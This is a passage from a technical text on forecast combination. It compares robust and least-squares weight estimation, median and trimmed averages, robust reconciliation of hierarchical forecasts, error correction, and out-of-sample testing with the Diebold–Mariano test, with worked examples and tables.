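| Intercept, free weights | 22.44 | 23.64 |
| Intercept, weights sum to one | 17.91 | 23.55 |
| No intercept, free weights | 23.57 | 16.02 |
| No intercept, weights sum to one | 16.71 | 13.20 |

The best result came from least trimmed squares (LTS) with no intercept and weights that sum to one, which was 21% better than least squares in the same form. With an intercept, LTS did worse than least squares in both versions.

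These results depend on a few quarters. In the form without an intercept and with weights that sum to one, least squares had the smaller sum of squared errors over the first nine of the 13 quarters, 8.75 against 12.35 for LTS. Over the last four, its sum was 7.96, against only 0.85 for LTS. With an intercept, LTS did worse than least squares in both forms only because of the first quarter of 1985. Without that quarter, its sum would have been slightly smaller, at 19.61 against 20.20 with free weights and 14.90 against 15.20 with weights that sum to one.

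Víšek started the comparison in the second quarter of 1982 because the combined forecast for the first quarter had a very large error. The Henley Centre's forecast for that quarter probably contributed. It is recorded as −1.75, although the centre forecast 1.45 for the quarter before and 1.64 for the quarter after, and actual growth was 3.11. Without the minus sign the forecast would be close to those two, so the sign may be a typing error. The quarter is still used to estimate the later weights, and it acts as a leverage point. The data also contain outcome outliers, since all five forecasts were between 2.8 and 6.3 points too high in each of the last three quarters of 1979. LTS can discard both the leverage point and the outcome outliers, but Víšek does not state how many periods it was allowed to discard.

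The comparison does not include the plain average, but the printed data are enough to compute it.

| Method, no estimated weights | Sum of squared errors, same 13 quarters |
|---|---|
| London Business School alone | 12.54 |
| Median of the five forecasts | 20.73 |
| Plain average | 21.47 |
| Average without the highest and lowest forecast | 21.70 |

Estimated weights, whether from least squares or LTS, did better than the plain average here as long as the regression had no intercept and the weights summed to one. But the London Business School's own forecasts were better than any combination. A forecaster could have chosen them without hindsight, because the School had the smallest sum of squared past errors at the start of each of the 13 quarters. However, a forecaster who followed the best past record would have done very badly in the omitted quarter. The Henley Centre had the best record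 up to the end of 1981, and its error of 4.86 in the next quarter would have added 23.6 to the total of squared errors.

Thirteen quarters of data from one country are too few to show that trimming is better in general. Víšek concluded that a large study with more contaminated data was still needed.

### Why the sum-to-one constraint helps

Víšek's main result is theoretical, and it concerns the constraint more than the choice between LTS and least squares. Write f for the row of new forecasts, including a 1 for the intercept, and V for the variance factor of the estimator, as before. In large samples, the variance that the estimated weights add to the combined forecast is

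V·f(F′F)⁻¹f′

with an intercept and free weights. Imposing a zero intercept and weights that sum to one subtracts

V·f(F′F)⁻¹S′(S(F′F)⁻¹S′)⁻¹S(F′F)⁻¹f′,

where S is a matrix with two rows, one that picks out the intercept and one that adds up the weights. This second expression is never negative, so the constraint cannot increase the variance.

Clemen had proved the same for least squares, and Rubio, Aguilar and Víšek had extended it to M-estimators. In their numerical illustration, M-estimators with a redescending ψ gave the best results. The loss function affects only V, so the constraints give the same proportional gain for every loss. Averaged over the past periods, f(F′F)⁻¹f′ equals the number of coefficients divided by the number of periods. With five forecasts and 21 quarters, this average is 6/21 = 0.29 without the constraints and 4/21 = 0.19 with them, so the constraints remove a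 third of the estimation variance.

The gain shrinks in proportion to the length of the record. It also depends on the constraints being true, and biased forecasts violate them.

### Absolute loss on electricity prices and interest rates

Electricity prices jump when demand nears the limit of supply, so a robust loss should suit them. Nowotarski, Raviv and colleagues (2014), in *An empirical comparison of alternative schemes for combining electricity spot price forecasts*, tested seven averaging schemes and one selection scheme on day-ahead prices in three European and US markets. Combining usually helped, but not uniformly across markets and periods. Plain least squares and Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by its estimated probability of being correct, were unsuitable. The plain average did well unless one individual method was clearly better than the others. Constrained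 least squares was a compromise that also worked in that case.

Their schemes included regression with absolute loss, which *A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices* (2023) describes as the simplest remedy for squared loss's sensitivity to outliers. In later work on prediction intervals, members of the same group kept only absolute-loss regression and the plain average, which they considered robust and accurate. The evidence therefore favours absolute loss over unrestricted least squares, but not over the plain average.

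Quantile regression extends absolute-loss regression by multiplying positive errors by q and the absolute values of negative errors by 1 − q. The two are equivalent at q = 0.5. Other values of q give combining weights for other quantiles, such as the price that the market will exceed in one hour out of twenty. *A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices* uses quantile regression as its main method of combining forecasts for the Australian market.

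*Forecasting the U.S. Treasury Yield Curve* (Liu and Cheng, 2026) compares absolute and squared loss on equal terms, using each to combine monthly forecasts of US Treasury yields at 15 maturities, from three months to thirty years. One pool contained ten random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and another added ten linear models of the yield curve. Both losses used non-negative weights that sum to one and a rolling window of 24 months. The absolute-loss version also has a penalty, but it is proportional to the sum of the weights, which is always one, so it has no effect.

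The choice of combination rule made little difference within the pool of forests. For the mixed pool, Liu and Cheng list absolute loss, but not squared loss, among the methods with lower errors at most maturities, along with weights based on past ranks and several rules that penalise the worst errors. They explain that these methods limit the influence of the linear models, whose errors were large at longer horizons.

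The forests' results may be unreliable. Their errors hardly grew between one month and twelve months ahead, which is surprising for interest rates. Liu and Cheng's definition of the training window includes the month in which the forecast is made, paired with the outcome being forecast. If their program did this, the forests were trained on the outcomes they were meant to predict, and the comparison in the mixed pool mostly shows which rules put the most weight on the forests.

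Liu and Cheng also report the Sharpe ratio (average profit divided by its standard deviation) of a bond portfolio based on each forecast. For the forests, it was 1.170 with absolute loss, 1.156 with squared loss and 1.183 with equal weights. For the linear models, it was 0.547, 0.568 and 0.545, in the same order. These differences are small and do not consistently favour either loss.

### Robust jackknife averaging

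You, Wang and Zou, in *Robust jackknife model averaging*, use a robust loss to average regression models. The models differ in which explanatory variables they include. Choosing weights by the fit to the same data would favour the largest models, so the method first predicts each observation from fits that leave it out. Write p̂ᵢₘ for the prediction of observation i by model m. The weights minimise

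Σ h(xᵢ) ρ(yᵢ − Σ wₘp̂ᵢₘ),

where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The function h is a leverage weight, as in Mallows' version of generalised M-estimation. It equals 1 until an observation's leverage exceeds 1.5 times the average and then falls in proportion. With a convex ρ, the criterion is also convex in the weights.

Someone combining real forecasts can skip the leave-one-out step, because forecasts published before the outcome could not have been fitted to it. The remaining step is a robust regression with constrained weights, as in the earlier sections.

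In simulations by You and colleagues, the data had 999 random explanatory variables of declining importance. They averaged about a dozen nested models and compared 13 methods over 300 replications. The table gives the mean absolute distance from the true regression function for 100 observations, when the variables explain half the variance of the outcome. Where the explanatory variables contain outliers, these make up 20% of the values. In the table rows with outcome outliers, the errors follow a Cauchy distribution. The last column shows the ordinary jackknife method, which uses squared loss throughout.

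| Outliers | Robust, absolute loss | Robust, Huber loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.359 | 0.313 | 0.309 |
| In the explanatory variables | 0.351 | 0.348 | 2.509 |
| In the outcome | 0.457 | 0.412 | 3.478 |
| In both | 0.434 | 0.440 | 3.945 |
| None, but unequal error variances | 0.718 | 0.597 | 0.765 |
| In both, with unequal error variances | 1.300 | 1.275 | 9.230 |

When the data are clean and errors have equal variances, Huber's loss is about 1% worse than squared loss, and absolute loss is 16% worse. With unequal variances and no outliers, Huber's loss is 22% better than squared loss. With outliers, squared loss is worse by a factor of seven or more.

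These factors overstate how much robust weights can help a forecaster. The robust methods also fitted the individual models robustly, while the squared-loss method did not, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the weights from the effect of better-fitted models. Cauchy errors are also much more extreme than the errors of economic forecasts. The 13 methods do not include equal weights.

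The gain was smaller on medical data, where You and colleagues predicted the immune-cell counts of 218 women with HIV after about 96 weeks of treatment. They replaced 20% of the values of four explanatory variables in the training data with Cauchy draws. With 100 training observations, the mean absolute error was 0.605 for Huber's loss, 10% lower than the 0.670 for the squared-loss jackknife. Another robust averaging method, which used a different criterion for the weights, had an error of 0.607, so the choice of robust criterion hardly mattered here.

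The theory covers independent observations, and You and colleagues leave its extension to autoregressive models for later work. They prove that the weights approach the best ones, but at a rate no faster than the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the guaranteed distance from the best weights takes 16 times as much data. The criterion as written does not divide the residuals by a scale. Their threshold of 1.345 suited simulated errors with a standard deviation near 1, but a forecaster would need to rescale the residuals before using it.

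### Why equal weights are hard to beat

The plain average has no estimation error. Estimated weights come closer to the best weights on average, but they vary from one sample to another, and this variation adds to the forecast error. They beat the plain average when being closer to the best weights reduces the forecast error by more than this variation increases it.

Suppose two unbiased forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.44 and an error correlation of 0.5. The best weight on the first forecast is 0.68, which gives the combined forecast an error variance of 0.871. Equal weights give 0.910, which is 0.039 higher. Estimating the weight from n periods adds about V/n to the error variance, where V is the error variance under the best weight. This is because the estimated weight has variance V/Σx², where x is the difference between the two forecasts, and an error in the weight changes the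 combined forecast by x times that error.

With normal errors and least squares, V is 0.871, and V/n falls below 0.039 only after 22 periods. A forecaster with five years of quarterly data has only 20 periods and should therefore use the plain average, even though one forecaster's errors are known to be 20% larger than the other's.

Now suppose that in a tenth of the periods, an event that affects both forecasters equally triples the standard deviation of the combined error. The best weight stays the same, but with the factors from the section on loss functions, V rises to 1.57 for least squares and 1.13 for Huber's loss.

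| Method | Periods needed to beat equal weights, normal errors | Periods needed, 10% of errors three times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 22 | 40 |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 23 | 29 |

With Huber's loss, the record can be eleven periods shorter in the contaminated case, nearly three years of quarterly data, but must be one period longer in the normal case. Even so, 29 periods is a long record for estimating a single weight. With five forecasts, the regression estimates four free weights and the penalty for estimating them is 4V/n, while the possible gain from unequal weights need not be four times as large. The number of periods needed also depends heavily on how different the forecasters are. If their error variances were equal, the plain average would be the best combination and no record would be long enough for estimated weights to beat it.

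Claeskens, Magnus, Vasnev and Wang explained in 2016 that the usual formulas for optimal weights treat the weights as fixed numbers, but estimated weights are random. This randomness adds variance to the combined forecast and can bias it even if every individual forecast is unbiased. The guarantee that the best combination is at least as good as the best individual forecast therefore does not apply when the weights are estimated, whatever the loss function.

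### Outliers among today's forecasts

Robust regression does not protect against an unusual forecast for the coming period, because it sets the weights before that forecast arrives. If forecaster i is wrong by an extra 4 points, the combined forecast moves by 4wᵢ points. With five equally weighted forecasters, it moves by 0.8 points, but if robust regression has given forecaster i a weight of 0.5, it moves by 2 points.

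The median of today's forecasts protects against this. It is itself an M-estimate, from a regression with an intercept m and no other variable, in which today's forecasts take the place of past outcomes. The median minimises

Σ |fᵢ − m|.

Suppose the five forecasts of next quarter's inflation are 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 6.0, and the last should have been 2.2. The sum of absolute distances from the forecasts is 4.50 at the median of 2.1 and 6.32 at the mean of 2.84. Two forecasts lie above the median and two below, all with equal influence, so it does not matter how far away the 6.0 is. Other losses give the other familiar averages, or something close to them.

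| Combination of the five forecasts | Result | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.84 | Squared |
| Median | 2.10 | Absolute |
| Trimmed mean (without the highest and lowest) | 2.13 | |
| Winsorised mean (highest and lowest moved to the next value) | 2.14 | |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 2.15 | Huber |
| Biweight, c = 4.685 | 2.05 | Biweight |

The MAD of the five forecasts around their median is 0.30, and Huber's loss and the biweight both use it as their measure of spread. If all five forecasts had been right, the plain average would have been 2.08. The winsorised mean and Huber's estimate are close because both keep the extreme forecast but limit its influence. The biweight gives it no weight and averages the other four.

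*Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* reports that Jose and Winkler (2008) found trimmed and winsorised means to be more accurate and more robust than the plain average, particularly when the individual forecasts varied widely. Later studies found that trimming also reduces the risk of large errors for both point and probability forecasts.

Protection against outliers usually adds little error variance. If five forecasters have independent normal errors with variance v, the plain average has variance 0.20v and the median 0.29v. But forecasters share most of their error, and neither method can reduce the shared part. If the error correlation is 0.9, the variance is 0.929v for the median and 0.920v for the average, a difference of 1%. On the British growth data, the median's sum of squared errors was 3% lower than the average's.

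Trimming can also remove the best forecast. For the first quarter of 1982, which Víšek left out, the five forecasts were −1.75, 0.31, 1.00, 1.00 and 2.79, and growth was 3.11. The average was 0.67, the median 1.00 and the trimmed mean 0.77. Trimming removed −1.75, a probable typing error, but also 2.79, the only forecast close to the outcome. The median missed by 2.1 points because most of the forecasts were much too low.

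The table shows which methods protect against which outliers. "MM" stands for MM-estimation.

| Outlier | Least squares | Huber weights | MM weights | Plain average | Median or trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past shock to the outcome | Weights distorted | Protected | Protected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Past wild forecast | Weights distorted | Weights distorted | Protected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
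| Wild forecast today | Enters with the forecaster's weight | Enters with the forecaster's weight | Enters with the forecaster's weight | Enters with weight 1/N | Protected |
| Shock to the outcome today | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection |

A forecaster who wants both kinds of protection can limit today's extreme forecasts first, for example by moving any forecast more than three MADs from the median to that limit, and then apply robust weights. In the example, this changes the 6.0 to 2.99. But the weights were estimated from unaltered past forecasts, so the rule should apply only to forecasts that look like mistakes. If the weights are non-negative, another option is a weighted median, the forecast at which the weights, added from the lowest forecast up, reach one half.

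*Regularized Ensemble Forecasting* combines past and present information in a single step. Write dᵢ for the distance of forecast i from the centre of today's forecasts and sᵢ for the weight that its past record suggests. In its simplest form, the method chooses non-negative weights that sum to one and minimise

Σ wᵢ²dᵢ² + λ Σ (wᵢ − sᵢ)².

A large λ keeps the weights close to sᵢ, and a small λ favours forecasts near the centre. If every sᵢ is the same, wᵢ is proportional to 1/(1 + dᵢ²/λ), which is the robustness weight of the Student-t loss. The method is then one step of M-estimation across the forecasters. On Walmart sales and the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, it beat methods that used only past performance or only current forecasts. It worked consistently well when past performance and current forecasts had a balanced influence on the weights. The sᵢ should still come from a robust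 fit.

### Robust reconciliation

Forecasters often predict a total and its parts separately, so the forecasts do not add up. Reconciliation adjusts all of them until they do. The standard method minimizes the sum of the squared changes, after rescaling them to account for the variances and correlations of the forecast errors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation*, replace the square with a convex loss such as Huber's or the absolute value. They sum the loss over all the series at one date instead of over past periods, so the method protects against a bad forecast at that date, as the median does.

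Suppose a country has two regions with two cities each. The forecasts are 100 for the country, 50 for region A, 70 for region B and 25 for each city. The forecast for region B is out of line with the others.

| Series | Forecast | Squared loss | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 100 | 105.7 | 100 |
| Region A | 50 | 46.2 | 50 |
| Region B | 70 | 59.5 | 50 |
| Each city in A | 25 | 23.1 | 25 |
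| Each city in B | 25 | 29.8 | 25 |

Squared loss spreads the error across every series. Absolute loss changes only the wrong forecast, for a total loss of 20, because any other solution would have to change several forecasts. Absolute loss is less helpful when the error is in a city forecast. If one city in region B had a forecast of 45 and region B had 50, the two city forecasts would have to fall by 20 between them, and every way of dividing the 20 would give the same loss.

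Wang and colleagues found the same kind of spreading in simulations. They built a hierarchy from nine series, three with Cauchy errors and six with normal errors, and forecast up to 12 periods ahead. Reconciliation with squared loss, assuming equal, uncorrelated errors, raised the root mean squared error of the six normal series by 19%, while reconciliation with absolute loss lowered it by 1.2%. When all series had normal errors, the gains from reconciliation were small and differed little between the two losses.

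They also used monthly data on nights spent away from home by Australian travellers from 1998 to 2016. The hierarchy has 105 distinct series, covering the nation, its states, and smaller zones and regions. The table shows the percentage change in root mean squared error compared with the unreconciled forecasts, which came from exponential smoothing. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Loss | Assumed error structure | Nation, 1 month ahead | Nation, 1–12 months | Regions, 1 month ahead | Regions, 1–12 months |
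|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Equal and uncorrelated | −0.45 | −0.39 | −1.31 | −1.14 |
| Absolute | Equal and uncorrelated | −1.59 | −1.71 | −5.04 | −5.08 |
| Squared | Estimated correlations | −6.34 | 7.07 | −11.36 | −0.14 |
| Absolute | Estimated correlations | 131.80 | 179.98 | 56.66 | 122.85 |

Squared loss gave the best forecasts one month ahead, and absolute loss gave the best over longer horizons. The one-month advantage of squared loss comes from the estimated correlations, not from the loss itself. When both losses assume equal and uncorrelated errors, absolute loss is better at every horizon in the table. The estimated correlations are based on one-month errors, which may be why they make the national forecasts worse at longer horizons.

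Combining absolute loss with estimated correlations more than doubled the national errors. The method first uses the correlations to transform the forecasts into uncorrelated mixtures of many series. Absolute loss then leaves most of these mixtures unchanged and changes a few by large amounts, and these changes can be any size when converted back into the original series.

Wang and colleagues found that Huber's loss gave the same results as squared loss, to two decimals, when the errors were assumed to be uncorrelated and have equal variances. They set the loss's threshold at 1.345 times the standard deviation of the forecast errors, but reconciliation usually changes a forecast by much less than its typical error, so few if any changes can have reached the threshold. Scaling the threshold to the size of the changes would make it affect the results.

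## When robust weights forecast worse, and how to test for it

Using a robust loss to discount large errors assumes that they will not recur. If they mark the start of a lasting change, the discounted periods were the most useful data, and the robust weights can forecast worse than least-squares weights.

### Twelve periods with a change near the end

Take two forecasts whose weights sum to one, and let the difference between them, x, alternate between 1 and −1. The best weight on forecast 1 is 0.6 for nine periods and 0 for the last three, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Because x is always 1 or −1, every period counts equally and implies its own weight, d/x. Suppose these weights are

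0.60, 0.64, 0.56, 0.67, 0.53, 0.70, 0.50, 0.77 and 0.43, and then 0.10, 0.00 and −0.10.

Least squares gives the plain average, 0.45. The biweight with c = 4.685 and a scale of 0.1 gives zero weight to residuals larger than 0.47 in absolute value. If the estimate starts at 0.60, the last three residuals are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in absolute value, so the biweight ignores all three periods and the estimate stays at 0.60. Huber's loss limits the influence of those periods and gives 0.54.

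The table shows the expected squared error in period 13 under two assumptions: that the change lasts, and that the three periods were accidents.

| Method | Weight on forecast 1 | Change lasts, best weight 0 | Accidents, best weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biweight from 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.370 | 0.010 |
| Huber | 0.54 | 0.304 | 0.013 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.260 | 0.020 |
| Least squares | 0.45 | 0.213 | 0.033 |

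The biweight is slightly better than the other methods if the three periods were one-off outliers, but much worse than all of them if the change lasts. Least squares has a smaller expected error than the biweight when the probability of a lasting change exceeds one in eight.

If the forecaster restarts the biweight from its previous estimate every period and keeps the scale at 0.1, the weight hardly moves even after dozens of periods in the new regime. Restarting from an absolute-loss fit works only once the new periods outnumber the old ones, which takes ten periods, or two and a half years of quarterly data. The weight adjusts sooner if the forecaster recomputes the MAD in every round. In the example, this raises the scale to 0.18, so the last three periods regain some influence and the biweight settles at 0.54.

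### Telling a lasting change from accidents

The dates of the rejected periods are the first thing to check. If three accidental outliers fall at random in twelve periods, the chance that they fall in the last three is 1 in 220. A cluster at the end is therefore evidence of a change, although a single episode such as a strike can also produce one.

The signs of the residuals also help, but only after each residual is multiplied by its x. In the example the last three values of x are −1, 1 and −1, and the residuals at a weight of 0.60 are 0.5, −0.6 and 0.7. Plotted against the date, they look like scattered shocks. Multiplied by x they become −0.5, −0.6 and −0.7, which all imply a lower weight on forecast 1, by about the same amount. Shocks to the outcome would agree in sign only by chance, but with three periods that happens one time in four, so the similar sizes matter as well.

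Accuracy around turning points is worth checking separately. Zhao reports that Lahiri and co-authors applied AFTER to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and found that, in many cases, a few large errors around turning points explained its performance. If a robust fit rejects the quarters in which recessions began, its weights may suit only periods of steady growth.

Weights can be slow to recover from a change in forecasters' biases. In Zhao's simulations, the biases of 30 forecasters changed once, halfway through the record. Just after the change, error relative to the plain average rose by more than 30% for outlier-protective AFTER but only 4% for inverse-variance weights. After 120 more periods, inverse-variance weights had fully recovered, while AFTER was still 10% worse than before the change. Measuring past errors over a shorter window did little to speed up AFTER's recovery.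 The cause was AFTER's long memory of past errors, not the robust loss, since AFTER with squared loss did slightly worse over the whole test.

Changes in the level of a series cause similar problems for single forecasting models. *Level Shifts, Temporary Changes and forecasting* (1995) concludes that untreated changes make point forecasts considerably less accurate, and that the loss of accuracy depends on how recently the changes occurred.

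Discounting outliers can still be right after a very large shock. Kim fitted a five-variable model to monthly US data from 1959 to 2024 with a multivariate version of Huber's loss. This model forecast the period after the pandemic more accurately than the standard model did, which suggests that the pandemic months provided little information about how the five variables normally move together.

### Using large errors that persist

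If the combined forecast was too low last quarter and tends to be too low again, the last error is useful information. *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, by Liu and Vasnev, adds a fraction γ of the latest combined error to the next combined forecast:

corrected forecast = combined forecast + γ × last combined error.

Write r₁ for the correlation between successive errors. If the errors average zero and have a constant variance, the correction multiplies that variance by

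1 − 2γr₁ + γ².

With γ = 0.5 this is 1.25 − r₁, so the correction helps only if r₁ exceeds 0.25. In Bates and Granger's airline example r₁ was about 0.54, which predicts a 29% fall in mean squared error. The mean squared error of the average actually fell by 31%, from 150 to 103.

A robust loss would waste useful information in the errors of the British output forecasts from the first section, where the straight line was too low four years running. Adding half of the previous error to each forecast would have cut the last three misses from 8.8, 6.1 and 8.0 to 5.3, 1.7 and 5.0, and their total squared error by 69%.

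After a passing shock the correction does harm. A shock of 6 raises the next forecast by 3, when nothing is wrong any longer.

Liu and Vasnev tested the method on one-quarter-ahead forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, mostly from 1969 to mid-2025. The table gives the root mean squared error with γ = 0.5 divided by that of the uncorrected average, so values below one are improvements. The pandemic quarters are those from 2020 to 2022.

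| Variable | Last quarter's error, all quarters | Last quarter's error, no pandemic | Estimate of last quarter's error, no pandemic | Latest published error, no pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 1.16 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Output growth | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Industrial production | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Consumer prices | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.15 |

For unemployment, the correction gives a 14% gain without the pandemic quarters but a 16% loss with them, because it carried the huge errors of 2020 into later forecasts. For output growth and industrial production, the correction helped even with those quarters included.

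The first two columns use the latest forecast error, which was not available in time because each survey forecasts the next quarter before the current quarter's actual value is published. The third column replaces that actual value with the forecasters' own estimate for the current quarter, and the last column uses the most recent known error. With either substitute, γ = 0.5 worsens the forecasts for three or all four variables. A smaller γ limits the harm, but the remaining gains are small except for unemployment and, since 2022, consumer prices. The method looks more useful for series whose actual values appear before the next forecast is due, such as daily sales.

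The correlation between errors can also change. In Liu and Vasnev's simulations, two forecasters' errors were strongly persistent for 60 periods and then nearly independent for 60 more. After the change, correcting with γ = 0.5 raised the mean squared error by 11%, and using a γ estimated from past errors raised it by 21%. When persistence rose instead, the same two corrections cut it by 45% and 38%. A fixed, moderate γ therefore seems safer than an estimated one.

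A forecaster can estimate γ and the combination weights together by regressing y minus γ times its previous value on the forecasts, each minus γ times its own previous value. An outlier then enters two rows of the data, once at full size and once multiplied by −γ, so a forecaster using a robust loss in this regression should expect twice as many discounted periods.

### Testing the methods out of sample

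The test should imitate what the forecaster would have done at each date.

1. Choose the methods before looking at the results: least squares, Huber's loss, an MM-estimate, equal weights and the median of the current forecasts.
2. At each date, estimate the weights, the scale and any tuning constant from the data then available. Zhao stands at the end of each quarter, uses actual values only up to the previous quarter, and takes them from their first release.
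3. Use a window of fixed length for the estimates, such as the latest 40 quarters, and score every method on the same dates.
4. Report the mean squared error and the mean absolute error, and list each method's three largest errors with their dates.
5. Repeat the comparison without the few worst quarters, and see whether the ranking changes.

Step 5 should drop the same quarters for every method, for example the three in which the plain average had its largest errors. If each method's own worst quarters were dropped, the scores would cover different dates, and a method with a few very large errors would look better than it is. The full-sample scores should remain the main result. Scoring only the quarters with extreme outcomes is also misleading, because it rewards methods that always predict extremes.

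If removing three calendar quarters reverses the ranking, the forecaster has to judge whether similar quarters will recur, because the averages do not show this.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

The usual test of whether a difference in accuracy is more than chance comes from Diebold and Mariano (1995). Write Dₜ for the loss of method 1 minus the loss of method 2 in period t, D̄ for the average of Dₜ over n test periods, and q² for its long-run variance, which is the variance plus twice the covariances between different periods. The statistic is

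√n × D̄/q.

If the two methods are equally accurate and the record is long, the test statistic roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. A negative value favours method 1.

Forecasts made several quarters ahead have overlapping errors. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) notes that the errors of ideal forecasts k periods ahead are dependent over at most k − 1 periods, so many forecasters add only those covariances to the variance. In short records the resulting variance estimate can be negative, which leaves the test statistic undefined. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse show in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (2017) that this happens frequently at realistic sample sizes. Giving the more distant covariances smaller weights, as the Bartlett method does, avoids the problem.

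The test has little power to separate two sets of weights on the same forecasts. With squared loss,

D = e₁² − e₂² = (e₁ − e₂)(e₁ + e₂),

and e₁ − e₂ is just the gap between the two combined forecasts. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 0.3 when the errors have a standard deviation of 1. D then has a standard deviation of about 0.6. Detecting a 5% difference in mean squared error takes about (2 × 0.6/0.05)² = 576 periods, or 144 years of quarterly data. A result that is not significant is therefore no evidence that the methods are equally good.

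Running many tests increases the risk of false positives. Zhao's survey exercise has 28 combinations of variable, period and horizon for each method, so about three would look significant at the 10% level by chance.

### What heavy tails do to the test

A single huge loss difference can hide even a large gain in accuracy. If one period has a difference M that dwarfs the rest, the average is about M/n and q is about M/√n. The statistic is then close to 1 in size, however large M is.

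Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, prove this result and illustrate it by comparing two forecasts of current-quarter growth in US nominal output. One is the median estimate in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and the other is a naive forecast of no growth. Nominal output nearly always grows, so the naive forecast should be much less accurate.

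| Period | Root mean squared error, survey | Root mean squared error, naive | Diebold–Mariano statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2019 | 0.37 | 1.66 | −7.27 |
| 2000 to the third quarter of 2020 | 0.59 | 3.77 | −1.92 |

The three quarters of 2020 increased the survey's advantage, but the result was no longer significant because the critical value here is 2.03. Iacone and colleagues recommend leaving such short episodes out of the evaluation. However, the choice between robust weights and least squares may matter most during these episodes, so it is better to report them separately than to drop them.

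A test by Andrews (2003) can assess the episode itself. For an episode of three quarters, it subtracts the mean loss difference from each quarter's loss difference, sums the three results, and compares this sum with those for every other run of three quarters in the rest of the record. The episode is unusual if its squared sum is larger than 95% of the other squared sums. In simulations with 80 periods and one forecast that was much noisier in the last period only, this test detected the difference 67% of the time, and the Diebold–Mariano test only 3%. Andrews's test needs a long record of ordinary quarters. With nine earlier periods, as in the example above, there are only seven runs to compare with.

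Heavy tails can also make the test find differences that do not exist, because the normal approximation requires the loss differences to have a finite variance. The tail index is smaller for heavier tails and must exceed 2 for the variance to be finite. Squaring halves it, as Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026) explain in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*. The squares of the inflation and growth errors that Harvey and Newbold measured have an index of about 2.5, just above 2. Comparing two combinations of the same forecasts is somewhat safer, because a shock to the outcome enters both errors and so appears in D multiplied by the gap between the forecasts, not squared.

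Frederiksen and colleagues simulated loss differences that averaged zero but had a tail index below 2. When extreme values were equally likely in both directions, the nominal 5% test rejected in 3% to 8% of samples, close to the intended rate. When 90% of them fell on one side, it rejected in 8% of samples of length 1,000 at a tail index of 1.9, 18% at 1.5 and 71% at 1.1. Longer samples did not fix this. The one-sided case matters here because robust weights can gain a little in most periods and lose a lot in a few.

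Their remedy is subsampling, which computes the statistic on many short blocks of consecutive periods and takes the critical values from the results. With a tail index of 1.5 and 1,000 periods, it reduced false rejections to 8%. They also compared ten methods of forecasting the risk of large daily moves in the Korean won, using 6,333 days of data. The standard test indicated that one sophisticated model beat the other nine, but with subsampling the simple rolling-window methods were no longer significantly worse than any rival. Forty quarters contain only 31 overlapping ten-quarter blocks, too few to locate the extreme 5% reliably, so for short records the list of largest errors is more informative than a refined test.

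### Why a robust score favours the robust method

Each method chooses the weights that minimise its own loss. Scoring the forecasts with the robust loss used for fitting therefore favours the robust weights, and it discounts periods with large errors a second time.

Suppose the mix in the twelve-period example recurs, so that the best weight is 0.6 in three quarters of future periods and 0 in the rest. The table compares the biweight weight of 0.60 with the least-squares weight of 0.45. The biweight loss uses a scale of 0.1.

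| Weight on forecast 1 | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Mean biweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.100 | 0.210 | 1.24 |
| 0.45 | 0.078 | 0.229 | 1.78 |

Least squares has the lower squared error but does worse on the other two measures. In the periods when the best weight is 0, the robust combination misses by about 0.60 and least squares by about 0.45. The biweight loss is at or near its maximum for both, so the smaller miss barely reduces it. The comparison on biweight loss therefore depends almost entirely on the ordinary periods, to which the robust combination was fitted.

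The score should reflect how much harm forecast errors do to the user. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) observes that econometricians are often imprecise about which feature of the distribution they are forecasting, and relates the loss directly to that feature. If the errors are skewed, squared error and absolute error can rank the methods differently, no matter how long the record is. The case for a robust method is much stronger if it wins on both scores than if it wins only on the one closest to the loss it minimizes.

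### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The rejected periods are the latest ones | A lasting change in who forecasts well | Fit the recent periods separately; use Huber's loss or a shorter window until the answer is clear |
| Residuals times x have the same sign and similar size in the rejected periods | The best weight has moved | As above; do not start the new fit from the old weights |
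| Rejected periods are scattered, and all forecasters missed together | Passing shocks to the outcome | Keep the robust weights |
| A rejected period contains one extreme forecast | A wild forecast or a recording error | Check the source, then use an MM-estimate |
| Rejected periods fall on turning points | The weights describe steady growth only | Compare the methods on recessions separately; consider equal weights |
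| Rejected periods all lie in turbulent years | One scale for calm and turbulent times | Use a rolling scale with a floor |
| Combined errors keep the same sign for several quarters | A persistent error | Add part of the latest published error to the next forecast |
| The forecast overshoots after a single shock | The correction carries the shock forward | Suspend the correction for that period |
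| The robust method wins on absolute error and loses on squared error | Skewed errors, or rare large errors that matter | Let the cost of errors decide; re-estimate the intercept as an average |
| More very large errors than the plain average | Too much weight on a forecaster who is usually good and occasionally far off | Set a minimum weight for every forecaster, or average the result with equal weights |
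| Least squares and the robust fits all lose to the plain average | Estimation noise | Use equal weights, or shrink towards them |
| A large difference in average loss, but a test statistic near 1 in size | One episode dominates the test | Report the episode separately and test the other periods |
| The ranking reverses without two or three quarters | Too little evidence to choose | Keep the simpler method |
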